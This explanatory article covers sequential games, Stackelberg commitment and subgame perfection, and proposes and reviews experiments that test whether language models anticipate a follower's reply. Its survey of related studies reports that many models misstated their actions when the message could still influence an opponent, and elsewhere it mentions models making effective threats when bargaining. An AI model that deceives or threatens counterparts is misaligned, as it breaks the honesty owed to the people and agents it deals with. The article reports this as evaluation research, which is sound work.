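# Testing strategic anticipation and commitment in language models with sequential games

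## First movers, followers and commitment

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. In a sequential game, one player, called the first mover or leader, acts first, and another, called the follower, sees that action before choosing its own. A good leader uses anticipation, which means working out how the follower will reply to each possible move and choosing a move based on those replies. A leader may also gain from commitment, which means making a choice that it cannot take back and that the follower can see. Researchers now use sequential games to test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, anticipate replies and use commitment. Most of the theory behind these tests is decades old, and one small game can illustrate nearly all of it.

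### Payoffs

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A game with two players and a few actions each fits in a payoff matrix, a table with a row for each of one player's actions, a column for each of the other's, and both players' payoffs in every cell.

Payoffs represent how the players rank the outcomes, and that ranking need not follow the money. Bonanno (2015), in the free textbook *Game Theory*, illustrates this with a British television show in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never earns Sarah less than splitting, but if she likes the even split best and would rather see Steven take the money than nobody,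 splitting is better for her whatever Steven does. Bonanno calls a table of outcomes without preferences a game-frame, and uses the word "game" only when the preferences are known. An experimenter who writes dollar amounts into a table has therefore specified a game only if the player ranks the outcomes by those amounts.

### The same payoffs in two orders of play

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) solves several versions of a game that is the standard example of a leader's advantage. The leader picks Up or Down, and the follower picks Left or Right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

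| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the two players choose at the same time. If the follower picks Left, Up earns the leader 1 and Down earns 0. If the follower picks Right, Up earns 3 and Down earns 2. Up is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it earns more than the alternative whatever the other player does. The follower has no dominant action. Its best response, the action that earns it the most given what the other player does or is believed to do, is Left against Up and Right against Down. A follower who notices that Up is dominant expects Up and picks Left, so each player gets 1.

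Up and Left together form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. No other cell is an equilibrium, because the leader would switch to Up from either cell in the bottom row, and the follower would switch to Left from Up-Right. Down-Right would give the leader 2 and leave the follower no worse off than Up-Left, but simultaneous play cannot sustain it because the leader could get 3 by switching to Up.

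In the sequential version, the leader moves first and the follower sees that move before choosing. The game tree starts at the leader's choice, branches to two points where the follower chooses, and ends in the four pairs of payoffs. The game can be solved by backward induction, which starts at the last decision and works back to the first, assuming a best response at each step. The follower will answer Up with Left, which gives the leader 1, and Down with Right, which gives the leader 2, so the leader plays Down.

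Economists call this result the Stackelberg outcome, in which the leader chooses the action that gives it the highest payoff once the follower has replied optimally. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who demonstrated the leader's advantage in 1934 for two firms deciding how much to produce, as Huck and Müller (1998) recount in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The payoffs in the table are the same in both versions of the game, and Down still gives the leader a lower payoff than Up against any fixed action of the follower. Down is now the better choice because the leader's move determines which action the follower takes, and this makes variants of the game useful as tests of anticipation.

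When players move in turn, a strategy is a full plan, with a reply for every situation that could arise, including those that never do. Suppose a follower plans to play Left whatever the leader does. The leader's best response to that plan is Up, and against Up no other plan earns the follower more. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, but the equilibrium depends on the follower playing Left after Down, where Right would earn it 1 instead of 0.

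According to the online economics library Econlib, Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter requirement in 1965 to rule out equilibria that make no economic sense. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision point and contains everything after it. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies are best responses to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the only such equilibrium of the Up/Down game, the leader plays Down, and the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right.

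### Committing to a probability

The leader can earn more than 2 if it can commit to a mixed strategy, which chooses between actions with set probabilities. A pure strategy involves no chance. Let *p* be the probability of Up. The follower then expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so it prefers Right as long as *p* is below one half. While the follower plays Right, the leader expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, and wants *p* as high as possible. Conitzer uses the example of 49 percent Up and 51 percent Down, which earns the leader 2.49. The leader's expected payoff approaches 2.5 as *p* rises toward one half.

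The follower must know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tosses a coin and the follower sees the result before replying, the follower can respond as if the leader had simply chosen Up or Down, and the leader will average no more than 2. The usual practical example is a patrol schedule, where an attacker may learn how often guards visit a terminal but still not know where they will be tonight.

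At an exactly even mix, the follower is indifferent between its two actions, but the leader gets 2.5 if the follower plays Right and only 0.5 if it plays Left. The usual convention, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is unique and takes one of two forms. It is either a single action with a single best reply or, as in this example, a mixture at which the follower has another, equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off.

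The leader can usually protect itself by moving its mixture slightly away from the tie, for example to 49 percent Up, for almost the same payoff. Bulinski and colleagues warn, though, that a leader too close to the tie is still exposed to a follower who makes small mistakes. A leader that stops at 45 percent Up gives away 0.05 in payoff but may have a good reason, so this choice isn't necessarily an error.

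*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses the same game with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs and correctly finds that commitment earns the leader 1.5 more than simultaneous play. Mixing accounts for 0.5 of that gain. The rest is available without mixing, because a leader who visibly chooses the second row earns 3, compared with 2 in the simultaneous game. The paper is therefore wrong to say that a leader restricted to deterministic choices captures none of the gain.

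Moving first is a disadvantage in some games. A player who visibly commits to Rock in rock-paper-scissors loses, while committing to play each action with probability one third does the player no harm. Conitzer explains that, more generally, the best mixed commitment never leaves the leader worse off than an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor or the leader can remove them by slightly adjusting the commitment.

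### Why a commitment must be visible and irrevocable

An announcement is a statement about a future move that does not bind the speaker. Economists also call it cheap talk. Conitzer points out that announcing Down achieves nothing for the leader in the Up/Down game. Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1 more by playing Up anyway. The follower can work this out, and plays Left. A binding choice that the follower cannot see also achieves nothing, because the follower faces the simultaneous game again and has every reason to expect Up.

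Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of how a bargainer can gain by binding himself, even though this makes some of his own options worse. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but saying so is useless because both know he would go higher if pressed. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

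The leader in the Up/Down game gains in the same way. Once it has played Down, it can no longer switch to Up after the follower has chosen Right. That switch would have given the leader 3, but the follower would not choose Right if it expected the leader to switch.

Schelling acknowledged that such devices are hard to arrange. The seller might find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released from the bet. Two bargainers who commit by letter may each sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them bound to incompatible positions with no sale. Much of the essay is about partial substitutes, such as union leaders stirring up their members before wage talks so that management can see the leaders have no room to retreat.

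Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the slightest noise in the follower's observation of the leader's move eliminates the first mover's advantage. Suppose that the follower receives a report of the move that is right 99 times in 100, and that the leader is certain to play Down. Then a report of "Up" must be a mistake, so the follower plays Right whatever the report. But if the follower ignores the report, the leader does better to play Up and collect 3, so the leader cannot be certain to play Down in equilibrium. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found something similar for many standard games when looking at the leader's move lowers the follower's payoff even slightly.

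Huck and Müller point out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens had shown in 1997 that noisy games of this kind also have a mixed equilibrium whose result approaches the Stackelberg outcome as the noise shrinks. To test the competing predictions in the laboratory, Huck and Müller had economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin play a game for money, with the same payoff structure as the Up/Down table. When the follower gave its best reply, the leader earned 3.20 marks from its dominant action and 4.80 from committing to the other action. Each condition had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

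| Chance of a false report | Leaders choosing the Stackelberg action, round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With practice, most leaders kept committing despite the noise, and most followers gave the reply that made committing worthwhile. This counts against Bagwell's result as a prediction about people, but not against its mathematics. In the first row, the leader's move was perfectly visible, the students were familiar with backward induction from a course they were taking, and every follower gave the best reply in the first round. Even so, a quarter of the leaders did not use their advantage. The slight decline by round five probably had little to do with misunderstanding. Huck and Müller attribute it mostly to boredom, and perhaps partly to concern for fairness.

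### Empty threats

A follower may also want to influence the leader by threatening a reply that would hurt them both. The usual example is Selten's chain-store game, in which an entrant decides whether to open a shop in a market that an incumbent holds alone. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent keeps a profit of *v*. If it enters, the incumbent can fight or give way. In the notation of *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026), the entrant loses *c* and the incumbent loses *x* if the incumbent fights. If the incumbent gives way, the entrant gains *k* and the incumbent gets 0. Here *v*, *c*, *x* and *k* are all positive.

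The incumbent would like to threaten a fight. But once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets −*x* from fighting and 0 from giving way, so it gives way. The entrant foresees this and enters. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, notes that "stay out, and fight if entry occurs" is also an equilibrium. If the entrant believes the threat, it stays out, and the incumbent never has to fight. Subgame perfection removes this equilibrium because fighting is not a best response once entry has occurred.

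Commitment would make the incumbent's threat credible. If the incumbent could bind itself in advance to fight, and the entrant could see this, the entrant would be sure to lose *c* by entering. It would therefore stay out, and no fight would take place. In Schelling's general description of such threats, the person making one has no incentive to carry it out, either before or after the event, but does have an incentive to be bound to it.

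Selten imagined an incumbent facing 20 entrants in 20 towns, one after another. Backward induction predicts that every entrant will come in and the incumbent will always give way, because a fight in the last town is pointless, which makes a fight in the town before it pointless, and so on back to the first. Selten doubted that real firms would behave this way and called the result a paradox. Later economists showed that the paradox disappears in long games if entrants think there is even a small chance that the incumbent is a type that always fights, because an ordinary incumbent then has reason to fight early and build a reputation. Dilmé and Kolb add outside news about the incumbent's true type, which gradually weakens that reputation. They find that if fighting is costly enough, some entry persists however long the game lasts. An experimenter who wants to study a threat on its own therefore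 needs either a game that the players play only once or a way to account for reputation.

### Four standard games

Most experiments with sequential moves, on people or on language models, use one of a few games. The solutions below assume that players care only about their own money, though Sarah and Steven have already shown that this cannot be taken for granted.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides a sum, say $10, and a responder accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. The responder should accept any positive amount, since it is better than nothing. The textbook chapter *Sequential games* shows that with whole-dollar offers there are two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one, the proposer offers $1 to a responder who would refuse $0, and in the other, the proposer offers $0 to a responder who accepts everything.

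In the dictator game, one player divides the sum and the other cannot respond. A player who wants only money keeps all of it. There is no response to anticipate, so a dictator who gives something away must have a reason other than money.

In the centipede game, two players alternate, and each can either "take", which ends the game, or "pass", which lets the total grow. In the six-move version in *Sequential games*, taking at once gives the first player 1 and the second 0, while passing to the end gives them 6 and 5. But at the last move, the second player gets 6 by taking and 5 by passing. Expecting the second player to take, the first player would take one move earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so the first player takes immediately.

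Passing can be sensible, though. Rosenthal (1981) introduced the centipede game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* and argued that players should assign their own probabilities to each later choice and reason backward from those. In the six-move version, a first player who passes once and plans to take at the next turn gets 3 if the opponent passes and 0 if the opponent takes. Passing therefore has a higher expected payoff than taking the sure 1 whenever the chance that the opponent passes is above one third.

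In the alternating-offers game, a player who rejects a proposal makes the next one, and the sum shrinks with every delay. Suppose that $100 falls to $90 after one rejection and that the second proposal is final. The second proposer could then keep practically all of the $90, so the first proposer has to offer about $90 and keeps about $10. If there is no final round and each rejection shrinks the sum by 10 percent, the first proposer has a small advantage. The first proposer keeps about $52.60 and offers about $47.40, which is what the other player could get by rejecting the offer and proposing to keep the same share of the remaining $90.

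Language models now negotiate for their users, set prices and work among other software agents. In each job, a model's move changes what the other side does next. A model that treats the other side's behaviour as fixed will keep playing Up and get a payoff of 1 when it could have had 2, while a model that understands commitment may win better terms or make threats that work. Evaluators would like to know which kind of model they have before it is used to bargain.

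## How a fixed-payoff game can show anticipation

Conitzer's Up/Down game makes a good test because most simpler ways of choosing lead to Up, the wrong answer, so a choice of Down is informative. When the follower can see the move, the leader earns 2 from Down and 1 from Up. But a leader that looks for a dominant action picks Up. So does a cautious leader that compares the worst result of each action, which is 1 for Up and 0 for Down. A leader that looks for the largest payoff in the table also picks Up, because that row contains the 3. A leader with no idea what the follower will do, who treats Left and Right as equally likely, expects 2 from Up and 1 from Down, and so picks Up as well.

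Kindness doesn't explain Down either. A follower that plays its best reply earns 1 whether the leader plays Up or Down, so the leader can't raise its payoff. A leader that dislikes unequal payoffs has, if anything, a reason to play Up, since both players then get 1. The ultimatum game is harder to interpret because a proposer who offers half may want to be fair or may fear a refusal, and experimenters have to remove the responder's veto to find out which.

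A language model could still choose Down without anticipating the reply. It might favour an option for its label or place in the list. It might look for the cell that suits both players and pick Down-Right, the only one where the payoffs total 3 and both players get something. It might also have memorised the answer, a problem that *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) raises about tests built on named games. One choice of Down in one game can't rule out these explanations.

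A fixed-payoff game can show anticipation by keeping some or all of the payoffs constant and changing one other feature, so that a leader who anticipates the reply should change its move and a leader who follows a habit should not. No published experiment seems to have tested language models on the versions of the Up/Down game below. They are a proposed test, and the correct answers can be worked out by arithmetic.

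### Four changes to one game

The leader's expected payoff from each move depends only on how likely the follower is to play Right after it. Let *x* be the chance of Right after Up, and *y* the chance after Down. The leader then expects 1 + 2*x* from Up and 2*y* from Down. Down is better only if *y* − *x* is greater than one half, meaning that playing Down instead of Up raises the chance of Right by more than 50 percentage points.

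| Version | Chance of Right after Up | Chance of Right after Down | Leader earns from Up | Leader earns from Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible move, best reply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden move | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left always pays the follower more | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follower flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Follower errs 10 percent of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Follower errs 40 percent of the time | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

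**The follower cannot see the leader's move.** This makes the game equivalent to the simultaneous one. Because *x* and *y* are equal, the leader should play Up whatever it believes about the follower. The table assumes that the follower expects Up and plays Left. A model that is biased toward the second option in a list, or that aims for the Down-Right cell, will keep playing Down.

**Only the follower's payoffs change.** Suppose that Left always pays the follower 1 and Right always pays it 0.

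| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's payoffs are the same as before, and the follower still sees the move. But the follower now always plays Left, so Up earns 1 and Down earns 0. The leader can only work this out from the follower's payoffs. This version can expose a model that has learned the rule "a visible first mover should give up its dominant action". Such a model would pass the hidden-move version without considering the follower's replies. This version doesn't expose a model that looks for the cell that suits both players, because that cell is now Up-Left, so an evaluator needs both versions.

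**The follower flips a coin.** The payoffs and the visibility of the leader's move are the same as in the original game, but the leader knows that a fair coin will choose between Left and Right. Up earns the leader 2 on average, halfway between 1 and 3, and Down earns 1 on average. A model that assumes the follower will choose its best reply will wrongly play Down.

**The follower makes mistakes.** Suppose the follower usually gives its best reply but picks the other action with probability *e*. Up then earns the leader 1 + 2*e* on average, because a mistake after Up gives the leader 3 instead of 1. Down earns 2 − 2*e*, because a mistake after Down gives the leader 0 instead of 2. The two are equal when *e* is one quarter, with Down better below that and Up better above it.

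This last version shows why choosing Up in the original game doesn't prove that the leader failed to anticipate the follower's reply. The leader may have worked out the best reply to each move and then doubted that the follower would find it. Some of the students who failed to commit in Huck and Müller's experiment may have reasoned this way, although their doubts would have been misplaced.

An evaluator can remove the doubt by stating *e* in the instructions, then raise it in steps to see where the model switches from Down to Up. Mistakes near the threshold should count for little. The regret from the wrong action (the payoff lost compared with the best action) is 0.6 when the follower errs 10 percent of the time but only 0.04 at 24 percent.

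New payoffs guard against a remembered answer, but they can also change the follower error rate at which Down stops being the better commitment. If the leader gets 10 for Up-Left, 40 for Up-Right, 4 for Down-Left and 36 for Down-Right, Up is still dominant in simultaneous play and Down is still the better visible commitment when the follower makes no errors. With these payoffs, Down remains better as long as the follower errs less than about 42 percent of the time. At an error rate of 35 percent, the leader should therefore choose Down, whereas Up was the right choice with the old payoffs.

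### Two scores

The first score is the rate of Down when the follower can see the move, minus the rate of Down when it can't. Suppose one model plays Down in 80 percent of visible games and 75 percent of hidden ones, and another plays it in 60 percent and 5 percent. The first model scores 5 points and the second scores 55. The second model plays Down less often in the visible game, but there is much better evidence that it plays Down because of the follower's reply. A model that chooses at random or always plays Down scores 0. With 100 independent runs of each version of the game, the second model's score would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

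The second score is the share of the value of commitment that the leader captures. Garrido-Merchán uses "value of commitment" to mean what the leader gains over simultaneous play by committing in the best way. When the follower can see whether the leader chose Up or Down, this value is 2 − 1 = 1. A leader that averages 1.6 against a follower who always gives the best reply has gained 0.6 over simultaneous play, or 60 percent of the value.

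With only two actions, this share equals the rate of Down, so a habit of playing Down can inflate it. The model that scored 5 points on the first measure would capture 80 percent of the value of commitment. The second score is more useful in games with many actions, such as setting a price, where a leader that comes close to the best commitment should get most of the credit.

The score is also useful when the leader can commit to a probability. The leader's payoff can then approach 2.5, so the value of commitment is 1.5. Committing to Down outright captures two thirds of that value, while committing to 45 percent Up earns 2.45 and captures 97 percent. If the leader commits to 55 percent Up, the follower switches to Left, and the leader earns 0.55 and scores minus 30 percent. That leader has seen that mixing helps but misjudged where the follower switches. A simple count of right and wrong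 answers would not show the difference.

Both scores need a game in which commitment is worth something, which rules out rock-paper-scissors.

A follower's mistakes can also distort the second score. A leader that always plays Down against a follower with a 10 percent error rate averages 1.8 and appears to capture only 80 percent of the gain. But against this follower, Up would have averaged 1.2 and no choice would have averaged more than 1.8, so the leader captured the full 0.6 gain available.

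### The ideal follower and the actual one

A leader can anticipate an ideal follower by working out what a player with these payoffs should do, or anticipate the actual follower by predicting what this particular person or program will do. A leader can be good at one and bad at the other.

A definition of the first ability comes from *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which studies when a group of agents behaves like a single agent. The answer depends on how each member reasons. The paper begins with best-response rationality, which holds everyone else's strategy fixed and so always leads to Up in the Up/Down table.

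Under first-mover rationality, the agent assumes that others will adapt to its decision. It therefore needs what Jørgensen and colleagues call a belief model, which lists the parts of the situation that it takes to be agents and gives a payoff function for each. The agent considers every combination of strategies in which the listed agents give best responses and everything else stays the same, then plays its own part in the combination with the highest expected payoff for itself.

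With one follower, this gives the Stackelberg outcome. The leader chooses the action *a* that maximizes *u*(*a*, *r*(*a*)), where *u* is the leader's payoff and *r*(*a*) is the follower's best response. If the follower has several best responses, the leader may assume it will choose the one that gives the leader the highest payoff, as in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

Two of the changes to the game correspond to the two parts of the belief model. Making Left always pay the follower more changes the follower's payoff function, and replacing the follower's judgment with a coin flip removes the follower from the list of agents. If a leader responds to only one of these changes, that shows which part of the belief model it is using.

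Mistakes don't fit the definition so easily, because it assumes exact best responses. Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, proposes definitions for leaders and followers that are themselves language models, and one of them leaves room for an imperfect follower. In this framework, the leader selects a prompt, its model generates a message from that prompt, and the follower reads the message. The follower then selects a prompt of its own, from which its model generates an action. The definitions build on one another:

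- The follower's *rational response set* contains all its best responses to a given message. When there is a tie, the classical leader in Zhu's account plans for the response that is worst for it, the opposite of what first-mover rationality assumes.
- A *reasoning equilibrium* is a pair of prompts. The leader's prompt gives it the highest expected payoff given how the follower will reply, and the follower's replies are optimal for every message.
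- A *behavioral equilibrium* is the pattern of messages and actions that those two prompts produce. An outside observer could measure this pattern without seeing either prompt.
- In a *conjectural reasoning equilibrium*, the leader doesn't know how the follower works. It has a family of possible models of the follower, and it selects the prompt that does best against one of them. That model must also be the member of the family that comes closest to the follower's actual behaviour, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

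To apply the last definition to the Up/Down game, let the family consist of followers with different error rates. If the actual follower errs 30 percent of the time, the leader should settle on *e* = 0.3 and play Up, which earns 1.6 against 1.4 for Down. A leader whose family contains only perfect followers will anticipate the wrong reply, play Down, and earn 0.2 less.

An experiment can test the two abilities separately. To test whether the leader anticipates an ideal follower, the evaluator can state in the instructions that a program will move second and always pick its own higher payoff. To test whether it anticipates an actual follower, the evaluator can tell the leader which follower it faces, perhaps another copy of itself, and then measure how that follower replies to Up and to Down over many runs. If the follower plays Right 5 percent of the time after Up and 70 percent after Down,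 the leader would earn an average of 1.1 from Up and 1.4 from Down, so Down is the better move even though the follower often errs. Scoring the leader against the measured replies avoids penalizing it for the follower's errors.

### What "hidden" should mean

The definition of first-mover rationality doesn't require that anyone can see the leader's move. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents who share a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. Neither agent's choice depends on seeing the other's. Under best-response rationality, the agents can get stuck choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. Under first-mover rationality, each agent assumes that the other will adapt, so both choose 1.

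That works well when the two want the same thing. In the hidden-move version of the Up/Down game, the same reasoning leads to Down, which is a mistake.

People may reason in this way too. In 1997 the economist Colin Camerer suggested that knowing someone has already moved feels much like having seen the move, an idea called virtual observability. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, tested it on people with two games that each have a single equilibrium. One was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount, here between 4 and 8. Both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for the player who made it and minus a penalty for the other. Each player wants to claim slightly less than the other, so in equilibrium both claim the minimum.

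If the first player acts as though the second can see the claim and will undercut it, the first player should claim the maximum. In the experiment, first movers whose claims were hidden instead asked for less than second movers, averaging 5.57 versus 6.14, and chose the equilibrium claim more often, 37 percent of the time versus 15 percent. In the other game, where an investor decides how much to send and a trustee how much to return, the order of play made no significant difference.

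So the order of moves can affect people even when it gives nobody any information, and not in the direction the theory predicts. Earlier results are less worrying for games like Up/Down, which players can solve by ruling out dominated actions. Capra and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Werner Güth and co-authors that found no timing effect in such games.

Nobody knows whether language models share the tendency, so an evaluator should word the hidden version in two ways, one where the players choose at the same time and one where the leader chooses first but the follower can't see the choice. The right answer to both is Up. If a model plays Down more often in the second, just mentioning that the leader goes first has affected it. The first score is fairest when it compares the visible game with the one where the first move is unseen, because those differ only in what the follower can see.

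### The nearest experiments

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, November 2026) comes closest among existing studies to changing only the follower's payoffs. In it, six models played an uneven form of matching pennies, in which the Row player wants the two choices to match and the Column player wants them to differ. The table shows Row's payoff first, as a multiple of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000.

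| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set *k* to 2, 4 or 8. The only equilibrium is mixed, so each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent between their options. Column is indifferent when Row plays Top half the time, whatever *k* is, and Row is indifferent when Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*. Raising *k*, Row's prize, should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

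When a model plays Column, its own payoffs stay constant while its opponent's change, as in the games where Left always gives the follower a higher payoff. But here the players choose at the same time, so Column has to predict Row's move and cannot influence it.

Three of the models were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and three had open weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). For every combination of role and *k*, each open model gave 1,440 answers and each commercial model gave 360. The results here come from runs in which the models reasoned in writing before answering.

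As Row, all six models chose according to their own prize. At *k* = 8 they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of answers, compared with 50 percent in equilibrium. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt introduced the game in 2001, and their human subjects chose Top 96 percent of the time.

Five of the six models played Left less often as Column when Row's prize rose from 2 to 4. When the prize rose from 4 to 8, the equilibrium share of Left fell from 25 to 12.5 percent, but four of those five models changed their share by less than three percentage points. The fifth, Luna, went from 33.6 to 23.1 percent. The sixth model, Nemotron, stayed at about 47 percent because it nearly always chose whichever action was listed first.

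This is some evidence that models take the other side's incentives into account. How well they do so is harder to judge, because the equilibrium is the right benchmark only against an ideal opponent. Against a Row player who picks Top 95 percent of the time, Column earns 1.95 from Right and 1.05 from Left, while the equilibrium mix for *k* = 8 would earn about 1.84. Column should therefore always play Right against opponents like the models in the study or Goeree and Holt's subjects, even though a cleverer opponent could exploit it. The prompt described the opponent only as "another participant", so a departure from equilibrium could reflect either a failure to reason about Row or a good guess about how Row would play. Researchers use other games to measure how many steps of such reasoning a player takes.

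The study also found that models have trouble acting at random. Foster read 68 of the written answers. In all the sampled answers from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all of Haiku's as Column, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In a separate task with no opponent, each model had to pick one letter with a given probability. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini picked the likelier letter every time, and Luna picked the other one in only 6 of 960 answers. When the models could call a random number generator, every model's average error across all the tested probabilities fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less.

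The generator helped less in the game because models didn't always use it. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 percent of decisions at *k* = 2 but in only 7 percent at higher values of *k*, where its own prize made Top look attractive.

These results support using games in which the right answer is a single action, as in the four versions of Up/Down, because poor randomization then can't be mistaken for poor anticipation. To test commitment to a probability, an evaluator should have the model state the probability and a program make the draw.

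The order in which the actions are listed can also distort the results. At *k* = 2 the two actions are equivalent, and Gemma 4 picked the first one listed in all 1,440 of its answers as Row. Foster had balanced the order across prompts, so each action was chosen exactly 50 percent of the time, which looks like perfect mixing. In the Up/Down game, the same bias would produce a 50 percent rate of Down. Comparing this rate with the rate in the hidden version would reveal the bias, because both would be 50 percent.

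Other experiments come closer to changing the order of play alone. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, kept the payoffs of matching pennies constant and varied only the timing of the opponent's move. In the standard order, the model chose an action and sent a message about it, and then the opponent chose. In the other order, the opponent had already chosen, so the message could not affect the outcome. They tested 18 models, from GPT-3.5 and the Claude 3 family to Qwen 3 and GPT OSS, 144 times in each condition.

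Eleven of the 18 models misstated their action significantly more often when the opponent could still react than when it could not. At the 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 tests. Models that did better on a test of causal reasoning tended to show a larger difference, with a rank correlation of 0.59, though the correlation with a second reasoning test was not significant.

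Taylor and Bergen's difference score works like the first score for Up/Down, and it shows that many models respond to whether the other side can still be influenced. But the sender in their game gives up nothing by sending a misleading message. Up/Down is a more demanding test because the leader has to give up an action that looks better in every column.

An evaluator learns less from simply swapping the players' roles. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) compares how often models win when they move first and when they move second, and finds that the gap is mostly within five percentage points. But the second player also has a different task, so the gap could be small whether or not a model anticipates well. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models and put leader-follower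 games in their own category. Comparing categories can't isolate the effect of the order of play if the games also differ in other ways.

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) study Gemma 3 12B on five classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. They list simultaneous and sequential choice among their variations but do not break down their results by order of play. Their prompts can name a goal such as Nash equilibrium and encourage backward induction. That suits their purpose of training models to reach chosen outcomes, but a test of anticipation should show whether the model uses backward induction without being prompted to. The instructions should state only that the leader's aim is to earn as many points as possible.

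The missing experiment is small enough to be practical. It would use seven versions, the six in the table plus one with the second wording of the hidden move. With Foster's 12 arrangements of letters and listing order, and 40 answers to each, every model would make 3,360 short decisions. That is less than half of the 8,640 that each open model made in a single condition of the matching pennies study.

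## Scoring models against solved games

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest thing to a direct measurement comes from games that a computer has already solved. Because the best move is known at every point, an evaluator can check each of the model's moves against it.

### Exam questions

The early tests of this kind were exams. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 skills, from addition to voting rules, and uses GPT-4 Turbo to generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 49 of them. Backward induction and subgame perfection are separate skills on the list. The sample question on backward induction describes a game with six possible endings, in which Alice chooses A or B, Bob replies, and Alice sometimes moves again.

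| Moves | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 4 | 3 |
| A, D, G | 6 | 2 |
| A, D, H | 3 | 6 |
| B, E, I | 5 | 4 |
| B, E, J | 1 | 7 |
| B, F | 2 | 5 |

In the question, Alice must choose between G and H after A and D. G gives her 6 and H gives her 3, so the answer is G. Despite its label, the question only requires picking the larger of two numbers. The sample question on subgame perfection has the same weakness. A player must respond to an offer of $30 out of $100 in an ultimatum game, and that response is also the last move.

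A question about Alice's first move would test more. Alice would choose G over H, so Bob would get 2 from D and 3 from C, and he picks C. Alice would choose I over J, so Bob would get 4 from E and 5 from F, and he picks F. Alice therefore earns 4 by starting with A and 2 by starting with B. But a player who only looks for the biggest number would also start with A, because the 6 is there. Lowering Alice's payoff for A, C from 4 to 1 would fix this, because B would become the right first move while the 6 remained under A.

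Raman and colleagues tested 14 models on their questions, which they graded from 1 to 13 by difficulty. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, did very well up to grade 5 but did no better than guessing from grade 9 onward, the level of the questions on best responses. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat guessing.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TMGBench*, used payoff tables instead. If two players with two actions each rank the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) without ties, there are 144 types of game, and the benchmark covers them all. The model answers as a spectator and lists every equilibrium in pure strategies, or returns an empty list if there is none. One item looks like this, with A's payoff first:

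| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| A2 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

A2 gives A a higher payoff in both columns, and B1 gives B a higher payoff in both rows, so the only equilibrium is A2 with B1. Both players would prefer A1 with B2, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma without the usual labels.

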